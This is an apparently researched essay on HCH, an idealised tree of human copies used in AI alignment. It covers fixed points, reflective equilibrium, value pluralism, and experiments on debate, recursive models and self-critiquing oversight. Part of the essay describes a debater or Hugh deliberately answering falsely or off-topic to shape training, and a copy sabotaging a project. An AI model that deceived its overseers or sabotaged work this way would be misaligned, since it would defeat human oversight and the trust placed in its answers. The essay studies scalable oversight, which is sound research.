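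HCH could assign a Hugh to every group, so the number of checks isn't a serious obstacle for the ideal tree. Noticing the shared assumption is the greater difficulty. If Hugh takes it for granted, all 1,013 copies may do the same. Bowkis and colleagues list biases common to all the human reviewers as one source of hidden correlation, and in HCH every reviewer is the same man. They add that some parts of a question will still need judgment after any split, such as how much one can infer from a particular experiment about a system's real behaviour. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

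### When Hugh knows the truth and says something else

All these failures come from something Hugh doesn't know or see. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, alignment researcher Joe Collman describes one that could happen even if Hugh knew everything. Two debaters are asked what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question and describes a practical plan that would greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and he argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. The judge is told to pick the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares most about consequences may choose Bob, because this trains the system to offer more information of that kind.

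Bob could say "4" first and then describe his plan, but if answers have a maximum length, every character used on the question leaves one fewer for something more valuable. Collman concludes that under perfect play, the judge is deciding which message of that length would do the most good, and the answer will usually have nothing to do with the question. One reader objected that the judge could mark "4" as correct and still use Bob's plan. Collman's argument already addressed this, because the judge can use the plan either way and chooses Bob for the effect on future answers.

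Collman left HCH for later, but *Epistemology of HCH* applies the same reasoning to it. An altruistic Hugh may decide to answer a more important question than the one he received. He may also lie. If someone asks him how to make a dangerous virus more contagious, he might work out the truth and then deliberately give a false answer. HCH would reproduce the lie, and the answer could still be unique and settle at a finite depth. HCH would then have failed as a source of truth about viruses, though it may have succeeded as a definition of enlightened judgment about what to say.

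The temptation is probably weaker inside the tree. A Hugh who asks for the sum of two numbers needs the sum, and his copy, who has the same aims, can guess that an unrelated message would spoil the work. But Hugh may not be able to tell whether a question comes from a copy or from somebody outside, and a copy who thinks the project is harmful could sabotage it.

Collman considered choosing a judge who always follows the rules, but he doubted that anybody would do so in all circumstances, and he wouldn't have wanted a system based on the values of someone who did. A more practical fix is to allow only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, which leave little room for changing the subject but also little for useful replies. Sometimes the only safe answer is to point out that the question rests on a misunderstanding, and Hugh can't do that if he may only say yes or no.

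## Questions of value, where reflection may have no single endpoint

Christiano's original aim was a machine that could work out what it should do and then do it. What it should do is partly a factual question. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way, so information is all he lacks. In a harder case, Hugh might know exactly what a suit costs and how many children the same money could save, and still not know whether buying the suit is permissible.

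Moral realists think this question has a true answer whatever anybody believes, so HCH could get it wrong, just as it could get the factors of 8,633 wrong. The philosopher Carlsmith examines a rival view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after an ideal process of reflection. If HCH is that process, its conclusions about value can't be mistaken, but it matters much more whether there is only one set of them. When two fixed points disagree about the length of a flight, a clock will show which of them, if either, is right, but a subjectivist has no such independent check when they disagree about the suit.

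### Reflective equilibrium

Christiano says that a person whose answers satisfy J = R[J] has reached a reflective equilibrium. The phrase comes from John Rawls, who used it in 1971 for the end point of a method for working out one's moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person starts from their considered judgments, roughly the ones they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain. They then look for general principles that would account for those judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they may revise either, and they continue until the two agree. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider every plausible rival principle and all the relevant arguments, though he doubted that anyone could ever do this.

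A tree of Hughs could get further than one person, because it can assign a separate copy to examine each principle and each objection. HCH is also unusually precise. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) observe in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that philosophers have almost never tried to state reflective equilibrium formally, although many rely on it.

But Christiano's condition, J = R[J], differs from Rawls's. Suppose Hugh, without consulting anybody, says on one occasion that lying is always wrong and on another that he may lie to a murderer about where his friend is hiding. Every fixed point contains both answers, even though they contradict each other, because the condition requires only that Hugh, consulting the machine, gives the answers it already has. The answers will agree with one another only if Hugh compares them.

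Rawls allowed that reflection might change someone's outlook completely. In HCH, a copy of Hugh may lose his religious faith by the end of his hour, but the next copy starts with his faith intact and has only a written report of why the first gave it up.

Critics of Rawls object that reflective equilibrium may have several end points. Two people, or even one person, may reach conflicting equilibria because different combinations of principles and judgments can fit together equally well. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who believes that it would be wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that no morally relevant difference separates the two cases. Giovanni can consistently hold any two of these beliefs but not all three. Carlsmith supposes that he would give up the third, though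 someone else might give up the second and stop buying suits.

Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the result might depend on where they started and how their reflection went. He set the problem aside, calling the method "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. That may be enough for a philosopher who wants to understand our sense of justice, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to build a machine that acts on the result.

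### One man with two stable views

Suppose Hugh is wondering how far he may favour people who are close to him, and five questions bear on this:

1. May he buy an expensive suit instead of paying to save a distant child?
2. Does distance itself make a moral difference?
3. May he pay for his daughter's piano lessons while strangers go hungry?
4. Does he owe less because thousands of other people could help too?
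5. May his government put its own citizens before foreigners?

Answering yes to all five questions fits the view that people may put their own first, and answering no to all five fits the view that strangers count equally. Both views are coherent. Hugh wants his answers to be consistent, so whichever question he gets, he asks the machine the other four. He then counts its four replies and his own hunch as one vote each and goes with the majority.

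On Monday his hunches are yes about the suit, the piano lessons and the government, and no about the other two. At depth 1 the five votes are his five hunches, so yes wins by three to two on every question. From depth 2 onward the machine's replies are all yes, and they outvote any remaining no.

On Tuesday he reads about a famine at breakfast, and his hunch about the suit changes to "no." That one change makes "no" win by three to two on every question at depth 1 and keep winning at every later depth, which reverses his views on piano lessons and foreign policy.

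Both views are fixed points for both Hughs. If Monday's Hugh had a machine that always answered no, he would hear four noes, overrule his own hunch and answer no too. Building up from his unaided answers picks one view, but the margin may be very small. Of the 32 possible combinations of hunches, 20 split three to two, and in each of those, changing one hunch can reverse the result.

Ranking the questions would leave one fixed point for each day, but the choice of ranks would determine the answers. If Hugh treats the question about distance as basic, answers it alone and derives the rest from it, Monday's answers are all no. If he starts with the suit, they are all yes. A strict ranking also conflicts with reflective equilibrium, in which people revise principles in light of cases and vice versa. T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who defends the method, says that it is incompatible with singling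 out any class of judgments or principles in advance as already justified. Ranking works by removing loops, so it would remove the two-way adjustment that Rawls wanted. A counter would allow a limited number of rounds of adjustment, but the hunches at the bottom would then determine the outcome, as they did on Monday and Tuesday.

### Who reflects, when and for how long

A different person might start with different hunches on all five questions, and the definition of HCH doesn't specify whose judgment to use, or from which day. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel raised a similar problem for theories that define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed, an approach he called "unworkable". One of his reasons, according to a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, is that people's outlooks change, so each person has a series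 of idealised selves, one for each moment, who may give conflicting advice. Picking one moment seems arbitrary, and combining the advice requires a rule for weighing one self's wishes against another's.

The amount of time allowed for reflection is arbitrary too. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for another thousand. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. HCH doesn't limit the number of copies, but it still limits Hugh to an hour, which may favour some considerations over others. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to buy a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. In an hour, Hugh can read the figures on lives saved but may not have time to take in what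 they mean.

Irving, who proposed debate, doesn't think people should try to reach the end of reflection. Interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), he said he would rather "go a little ways and then stop", because going too far is risky and likely to run into strange errors. That seems sensible as engineering, but somebody also has to choose where to stop.

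The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) in which the order and framing of moral cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can learn about such biases and allow for them. HCH could do this systematically by giving each possible order of the arguments to a different Hugh (120 orders for five arguments) and comparing the results. If the Hughs disagreed, that would show that order mattered, but not which order to trust.

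### What agreement would show

Suppose instead that every version of the deliberation reached the same verdict, regardless of who deliberated, on which day, for how long, and in what order they considered the arguments. A realist could take this agreement as evidence that the verdict was true. The strength of that evidence would depend on how likely they were to agree if the verdict was false. People who grew up in the same society, for example, may share a prejudice that no amount of reflection exposes. Carlsmith also raises the more exotic possibility of a wrong idea that takes over everyone who tries to become fully informed, whatever route they take.

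One check is whether the same persuasion would have worked for the opposite conclusion. If a fiery speaker could have convinced Hugh of anything, we learn little from the fact that he was convinced. Carlsmith finds this test useful but incomplete. People grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. Some ideas may also be dangerous because of their content.

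For a subjectivist, agreement would instead show that the choices HCH leaves open make no difference to this question, so the answer is determinate and there is nothing further to find. In the five-question example, if Hugh's hunches were all yes, three would have to change before his view reversed, so he would probably give the same answer on most days. This shows how firmly he holds the view, but a realist would still want to know whether it was true.

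Scanlon suggests dealing with disagreement by tracing the two lines of thought back to where they diverged and asking which decision there was better. Hugh's Monday and Tuesday answers diverged because of a newspaper report. If the report taught him something new about famine, Tuesday's answers are better informed, but if it only made him gloomy, he might do better to trust Monday's.

Sometimes nobody will be able to find a mistake in either line of thought. Scanlon would then call both views equally justified, and he regards this as pluralism because the verdict that they are equally justified is itself objective. A realist can agree with that verdict and add that at least one of the views is false. A subjectivist who relies on HCH has to conclude that HCH doesn't determine whether Hugh may buy the suit.

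### Objections to an ideal adviser

Several philosophers doubt that an idealised self could settle questions of value even in principle. Connie Rosati argues against the idea that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you, your "Ideal Advisor", would want for you. Norlin (1995) sets out two of her arguments in a review of her paper.

First, you may not care about what your adviser cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If the woman has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as a chocolate-lover's recommendations wouldn't move someone who hates chocolate.

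The second is that the adviser may not be a coherent character. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity changes your tastes, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Somebody who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Norlin answers that Rosati doesn't show such an adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. HCH looks closer to this second kind, since everyone in the tree is Hugh and nobody has to take on different personalities. But it has a drawback that the ideal adviser was supposed to avoid, because the billion copies Hugh consults share his flaws, such as tactlessness.

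Rosati also thinks that full-information accounts tie people too closely to what moves them now, which makes it hard to ask what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that our ideals are already part of what moves us. If Hugh wishes he were kinder, he can ask the machine what a kinder man would do, but he can't ask for more kindness than he can imagine.

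Sobel's other objections concern experience. He argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to judge another fairly. An adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, with their memory wiped in between, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that suddenly remembering a life is much like having lived it, and thinks the process might drive the adviser mad. The adviser might also see your ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead. HCH avoids these problems because no Hugh lives another life. But for the same reason, if Sobel is right about experience, HCH can't properly compare a monk's life with a sailor's when Hugh has lived neither.

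David Enoch asks why subjectivists idealise at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarises Enoch's argument using the example of a watch. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, you would have no such reason. Similarly, if Hugh's conclusions make things valuable, it's hard to see why his conclusions at depth 10 should count for more than his first thoughts.

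Sobel answers that idealising gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, you would cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order. You could do this without believing that any flavour is correct. Enoch was not convinced, and responded with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. If Sobel is right, his answer supports asking copies in HCH to find out what an option would be like. It gives less support to copies who argue Hugh out of his tastes.

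Carlsmith mainly worries about how to choose the process of reflection. The facts don't seem to single one out, because even someone with complete information would still have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. A person could use whichever process they now favour, but they may be torn between several, and they could never discover that their favourite was a mistake. They could instead use the process they would choose after reflecting, but that is circular.

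Carlsmith considers self-approval far too easy a test for a process to pass. Anyone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him believe that the brainwashing had helped him see the truth. This is a serious problem for the first definition of HCH, because M = H^M is a test of this kind, and the self-copying virus passes it. Building up from Hugh's unaided answers gives the result a better claim to be his, but it also makes the result depend on incidental details such as what he had for breakfast.

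### Living with several endpoints

One reply is to accept some vagueness. Carlsmith points out that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair makes the difference. Likewise, almost none of his possible idealised selves would want him to eat bricks or torture cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagreed about much else.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), a way to use this kind of agreement to set the goals of a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and would follow those wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

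In a comment on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky described the basic method. Suppose a man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI with an accurate model of how he decides could replace the beliefs in that model with its own better ones and run it again, and the simulated man would choose water. This requires separating what he wants from what he believes. Yudkowsky expected most of the difficulty to come from real human decision-making being too messy to separate neatly.

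CEV describes the result that people want from reflection, while HCH describes a procedure and leaves open whether it produces that result. HCH also returns whatever the Hugh at the top says, even if he would have said the opposite a day later. A more cautious designer could run HCH for many people on many days and borrow Yudkowsky's rule for CEV, acting only on the answers they share. Monday's and Tuesday's Hughs would then rule out torturing cats but have no shared answer about the suit. Failing to act on that question still has consequences, since the distant child may die while the money stays in the bank. Strict unanimity would also let one eccentric Hugh veto any answer.

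In their post, crazy88 and a co-author discuss a more flexible option inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade in a parliament. For example, Monday's and Tuesday's Hughs might agree on a cheaper suit and a donation. They argue that this option avoids at least three of Sobel's four objections, though not the worry about being better off dead. The proposal doesn't settle which versions get seats, and if most possible versions of someone have gone mad, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad". The parliament also needs voting rules, and Carlsmith doubts that anybody can show one set to be best without relying on values that are in dispute.

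The post defends CEV by arguing that it only has to give an AI enough information about people's values for the outcome to be what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live", not define what is good. An imperfect estimate might be enough for that. The same defence can be made for HCH if people use it as a source of advice. It doesn't help if HCH is supposed to define Hugh's enlightened judgment, because a definition that gives two answers doesn't determine which one is his.

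Carlsmith prefers to treat reflection as partly a matter of choice. A friend was upset to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, idealised selves are advisers he may listen to or ignore.

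One reader of the essay added that deferring to reflection is a good bet for people who are unsure of their values, but people with firm convictions may lose something they think worth fighting for. HCH's answer would then be advice, and Hugh would make the final decision. This works less well for a machine that has to act when Hugh isn't there to ask than it does for Hugh himself.

### How well people correct philosophical mistakes

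Wei Dai thinks philosophical truth seems to exist but is hard to define or even recognise, so his doubts don't depend on there being no right answer. In a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, he asked how much outside support and error correction people would need to work out their real values. He thought both Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind CEV, were too optimistic about this. He argued that people's views tend to diverge when they have no experiments or proofs to check their ideas against, as happens in politics and religion. He expected that even after somebody found a promising approach, it would probably take decades to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to build something like CEV.

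Dai saw Christiano's later proposals as especially demanding, because they put people under time pressure and have them read messages that a superintelligent AI may have written to manipulate them. If Dai is right, disagreement between Hughs is poor evidence that a moral question has no answer, because it may only show that Hugh is bad at finding it.

Participants discussed a scheme in which an AI keeps a group of people safe in a sealed "box" for a century while they deliberate. The group could settle some questions and leave the rest for the next century. Dai conceded that 10,000 of the wisest people on Earth might produce a reasonable answer. Another participant thought that one person thinking for a day would be enough, because the task was only to become somewhat wiser while keeping one's values, not to solve philosophy.

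Dai set a higher standard. They would have to be able to eventually solve every important philosophical problem, and would have to leave enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely. He asked how many people would vote to go back into the box after a hundred years without an answer. The other participant replied that life there needn't be grim, since the box could grow into something like a city and later a country.

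The people in that city would learn and have children, and their institutions would change. HCH has nothing comparable, because every copy is the same Hugh with the same blind spots. But he may be wise enough to know that he has them. He could answer "What should I do?" by recommending a longer deliberation, by more people, with nothing irreversible done in the meantime, just as a sensible Hugh would answer the question about Mars by recommending a measurement. Monday's and Tuesday's Hughs might both agree to that for the far future, but their agreement wouldn't settle what to do about a famine happening now.

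## What experiments with divided reasoning show

A Hugh who recommends longer deliberation by more people assumes that the extra deliberation would help. Ought hoped for a guarantee of this kind when it designed its schemes for dividing up work, namely that for any task and any "achievable" quality of answer, some finite amount of computation should be enough. But it also saw that every extra call to a worker is another chance for something to go wrong. Since 2018, researchers have run small tests of how answers change when more people or models share a task.

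### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve maths puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then a new player took over the notes and the code. The chain was meant to continue until somebody computed the right answer. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

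The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of only 72 minutes per problem, so many of the chains may have been too short. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay.

In HCH terms, this is a chain of Hughs who each work for a while and pass on their notes. The notes were a weak point. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending their whole ten-minute turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem, and one wrong line of code was still there at the end, probably because nobody had time to find it.

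Some players learned to label the notes that others could skip, or used their turn to tidy up and write a list of next steps. Goldhaber later said he hadn't learned much about factored cognition in general from the experiment, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the poor results.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

HCH is a tree of workers, not a single line like a relay. Ought (2020) tested small trees to see whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, with an argument for the claim. A second expert picked quotations to rebut the argument.

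At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims. Some judges decided whether these supported the main claim, and others decided whether the quotations supported one of them. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Accuracy was 55% at depth 0, 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2, but the trend is less certain than these figures make it look. Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments separately for each depth, after seeing the data. At depth 0, the chosen rule rejected 49 of 51 claims, about half of which were false, and the judges were just guessing. The score was 33 out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2. Two other rules for combining the same judgments gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Ought says the results don't show whether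 depths 1 and 2 really differ.

The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, seemed to fit quotations that called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, since one of them had finished college, but the evidence was scattered over the page and the second expert could reply only with quotations of about 200 characters. Other claims were true but failed because a reviewer had shown that a film was good without saying so.

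Ought concluded that the steps were still too complicated and that people disagreed too much about them. It proposed simpler steps, larger trees, and rebuttals in the critic's own words. It hoped that trees of depth 5 would do reliably better, though it had not yet shown that depth 2 beat depth 1.

### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people should expect such difficulties. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and predicts that it will fail in much the same ways as real bureaucracies. In his view, clean ways to split a problem are scarce, and people are bad at finding new ones. Assembly lines show that some work divides well, but he asks whether anyone can solve a problem like AI alignment without running into parts that are hard to divide.

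Wentworth bases this mostly on his own experience of growing organisations. A manager can explain a problem to the staff without splitting it up and still get back a solution to a slightly different problem. People who don't know a field also struggle to tell whose work in it is good. He saw coordination problems even at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared the same goals.

Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH for other reasons, doubted that this experience carries over. In nearly all of economists' explanations for why organisations waste effort, the members want different things. Copies of Hugh want the same things, and the tree has unlimited free labour, so he asked why those two advantages wouldn't be enough. Another participant answered with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they spent hours every week negotiating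 rules about infection risk until they agreed on a price for each unit of risk. The price helped because, even with shared goals, nobody could easily see how much a restriction burdened somebody else.

A defender of HCH argued that Wentworth had shown it to be inefficient, which nobody disputes. A cautious Hugh could spend more than 99% of the tree's effort on checking. He could also give the original question, unchanged, to many teams of copies of himself, who would try different approaches and criticise each other's work. The defender conceded that a trained system might not have the resources for this.

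Wentworth replied that some of the work can't be delegated. If Hugh can't tell an expert from a convincing fraud, he can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either. He could ask his copies which questions to ask, and they could ask theirs, but Wentworth wanted to know where that recursion ends and why its endpoint should produce a complete list of questions.

The objection seems right about the limits of delegation, but employees are an imperfect model for copies of Hugh. A copy knows what Hugh means by his words, so it should misread him less often than an employee would. The objection also concerns whether HCH's answers are good, not whether they exist.

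Ought's results don't settle the dispute. One commenter didn't expect a small group to solve hard textbook exercises this way without extra tricks. The commenter pointed out that Ought had chosen tests that would support a case for safety if they succeeded but wouldn't rule the idea out if they failed. A poor result from trees with about four steps is therefore weak evidence about trees with a billion.

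### Models that call themselves

Language models make larger trees practical. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long text outside the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the text and can call other models on pieces of it. At depth 0, it can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at depths 2 and 3, the models it calls can also call other models.

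The experiments tested two models on four tasks. CodeQA asks about large collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every entry in a long list, and in OOLONG-Pairs it depends on nearly every pair of entries. The scores below are out of 100, and "alone" means the model without the code or any calls.

| Model and task | Alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
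|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
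| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Increasing the recursion depth has no consistent effect. GPT-5 keeps improving on OOLONG-Pairs, the task with the most parts to compare, while Qwen3-Coder gets steadily worse on CodeQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's trouble at greater depths to its frequent programming errors, which spread once the models it calls also write code. Unlike in HCH, GPT-5's calls go to a weaker model, GPT-5-mini. The depth is also only an upper limit, which a model need not reach.

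Even when accuracy stays the same from one depth to the next, the answers may still be changing. GPT-5 got 92% of 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions right at both depth 2 and depth 3, so it missed 12 each time. If the two sets of 12 didn't overlap, its answers differed on 24 questions.

Results on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another, bear on Wentworth's claim that good ways to split a problem are hard to find. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems. With recursion of depth 1 it solved 50.6%, and with hints about how to split the problems it solved 65.6%. Recursion without hints raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93% but lowered the mathematics score from 26% to 5.6%. The hints brought the mathematics score up to 32%. The model was the same throughout, so much of the difference came from knowing how to divide the work.

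*Think, But Don't Overthink* tested two other models at depths 1 and 2 and found less encouraging results. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without recursion, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored zero without recursion, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. The zero is misleading, because in at least one run without recursion the model found the answers but didn't write them in the required format. On the easier task of finding one item in a long text, DeepSeek's decline began at depth 1, where it scored 85%, while Kimi fell from 100% without recursion to 90% at both depths. Each run had 20 questions, so one question is worth five points and the differences between depths 1 and 2 could be noise.

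One of DeepSeek's failures shows how dividing a task can lose the original question. The model had to report "magic numbers" hidden in the text. At depth 2, it instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. In another run, it spent 12 minutes re-checking answers it already had. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* leaves the output undefined if the calls never return to the top level, much as the least fixed point leaves such a question unanswered.

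### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and almost never with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

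The system gave each move to a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The call received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new positions. For each move, the system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted and kept making calls until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It finished the puzzle without an error.

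This is close to a real run of Hubinger's strategy, in which each Hugh carries out one step of a computation and passes on the rest. Errors were the main practical worry about that strategy, and voting greatly reduces them. Suppose that each call is wrong with probability e, that errors are independent, and that each move has only one tempting wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s steps right is

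(1 + (e/(1 − e))^k)^(−s).

If e is one in a thousand, a million-step task has practically no chance of succeeding with k = 1, a 35% chance with k = 2 and a 99.9% chance with k = 3. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the same formula, a lead of 11 votes would be enough for the 10^30-step computation that seemed to need an almost perfect model.

Larger pieces cost much more, because whole sequences of moves have to match before they count as votes for the same answer. With the same error rate, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that giving each call 1,000 moves would roughly double the total cost, and 10,000 moves would multiply it by more than 10,000.

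Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and if errors don't coincide too often. In two runs of the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, some moves were harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Before the system discarded long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on the same move more often than chance would predict.

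The experiment also supplied the two things that Hugh usually lacks. The prompt contained the strategy, and the puzzle determined what counted as a step. The experiment therefore supports the premise that workers can correct mistakes faster than they make them, at least on simple steps, but doesn't test whether they can find a good way to split a problem. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated these two questions, and they consider finding the best split automatically an open problem.

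### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a different kind of depth. Two people answer a question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both explanations and gives their own answer. At the next level, a new critic reads two such critiques and the original answers, and so on. The idea is that judging a critique may be easier than writing one, just as checking a proof is often easier than finding it.

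Each task had 64 multiple-choice questions, and the 32 participants had up to 20 minutes for each question at each level. In two of the tasks, people judged other people's work up to the third level. In four other comparisons, they judged answers and critiques from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on questions that most participants found too hard. The table shows the percentage that people got right.

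| Task and whose work people judged | No critique | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, other people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics, other people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Harder English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
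| Harder English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people judged other people's work, every level improved the results. Part of the gain comes from extra labour, since an answer at the third level draws on seven pieces of work. A majority vote of seven independent answers would have scored 57% in English and 85.9% in mathematics. A vote among three critiques of critiques, which takes at least as much labour as the third level, would have come within about three questions of the third level's score in both subjects.

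When people judged the models, accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four comparisons. The drops were small, one to three questions out of 64, but they provide no evidence that the earlier improvement would continue.

Models judging models gained little from critiques in most settings. Wen and colleagues compared how critics did after seeing two right answers, two wrong ones, or one of each. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was right 98.4% of the time after seeing two right answers and 1.1% of the time after seeing two wrong ones. At the third level, the figures were 98.9% and 1.3%. When the two answers disagreed, the model did little better than chance. Gemma 2 at first correctly answered 13.6% of the questions on which both answers were wrong, but this fell to 4.8% at the second level and 2.7% at the third.

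These critics mostly repeat whatever the previous level agrees on, so their answers could stop changing as levels are added even if nobody has found the truth, as with the Hughs who took a majority vote about Smith and Jones.

### Measuring whether answers settle

All these studies measured accuracy on tasks with known answers. Those scores are only indirect evidence about whether HCH has a single answer. If the answer to a question changes between depths 2 and 3, it hadn't settled by depth 2, and a falling score can show that errors are building up. But even if an answer stayed the same over many levels, that wouldn't prove that a limit exists, and these trees had at most three levels. Most of the larger tests also used models instead of people, and models may react quite differently to the replies they get.

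A more direct experiment would follow individual answers as depth increases. It would give the same questions to the same kind of worker at depth 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the time, the message format and the amount of text per worker held fixed. Some questions should have ranks, like sums, and some should tend to lead back to each other, like the five about the expensive suit. Each depth would need at least two runs, because if two runs at depth 3 give different answers to 15% of the questions, a 15% difference between depths 3 and 4 may be due to chance alone.

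The experimenters should also vary what the workers at the bottom are told. One tree could start from people's unaided answers, another from random answers, and a third from a set of wrong answers that fit together well. If two of these trees disagree on 60% of the questions at the bottom, 30% one level up and 15% at the next, the starting point is losing about half its influence at each level. The contraction condition would predict this, though testing a few starting points can't establish the condition for all of them. If the disagreement stays at 60%, the questions probably have several consistent sets of answers. If the answers alternate from one level to the next, Hugh is behaving like the contrarian.

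Experiments should put different people in Hugh's place, and the same person on different days, to show which answers depend on the person or the day.

The labour grows exponentially with depth. If each person asks three subquestions and works for ten minutes, one question at depth 5 takes 364 turns, or about 61 hours. At depth 10 it takes 88,573 turns, which would be practical only with models. People could do the shallow levels to let experimenters check whether the models' answers change in the same way as theirs.

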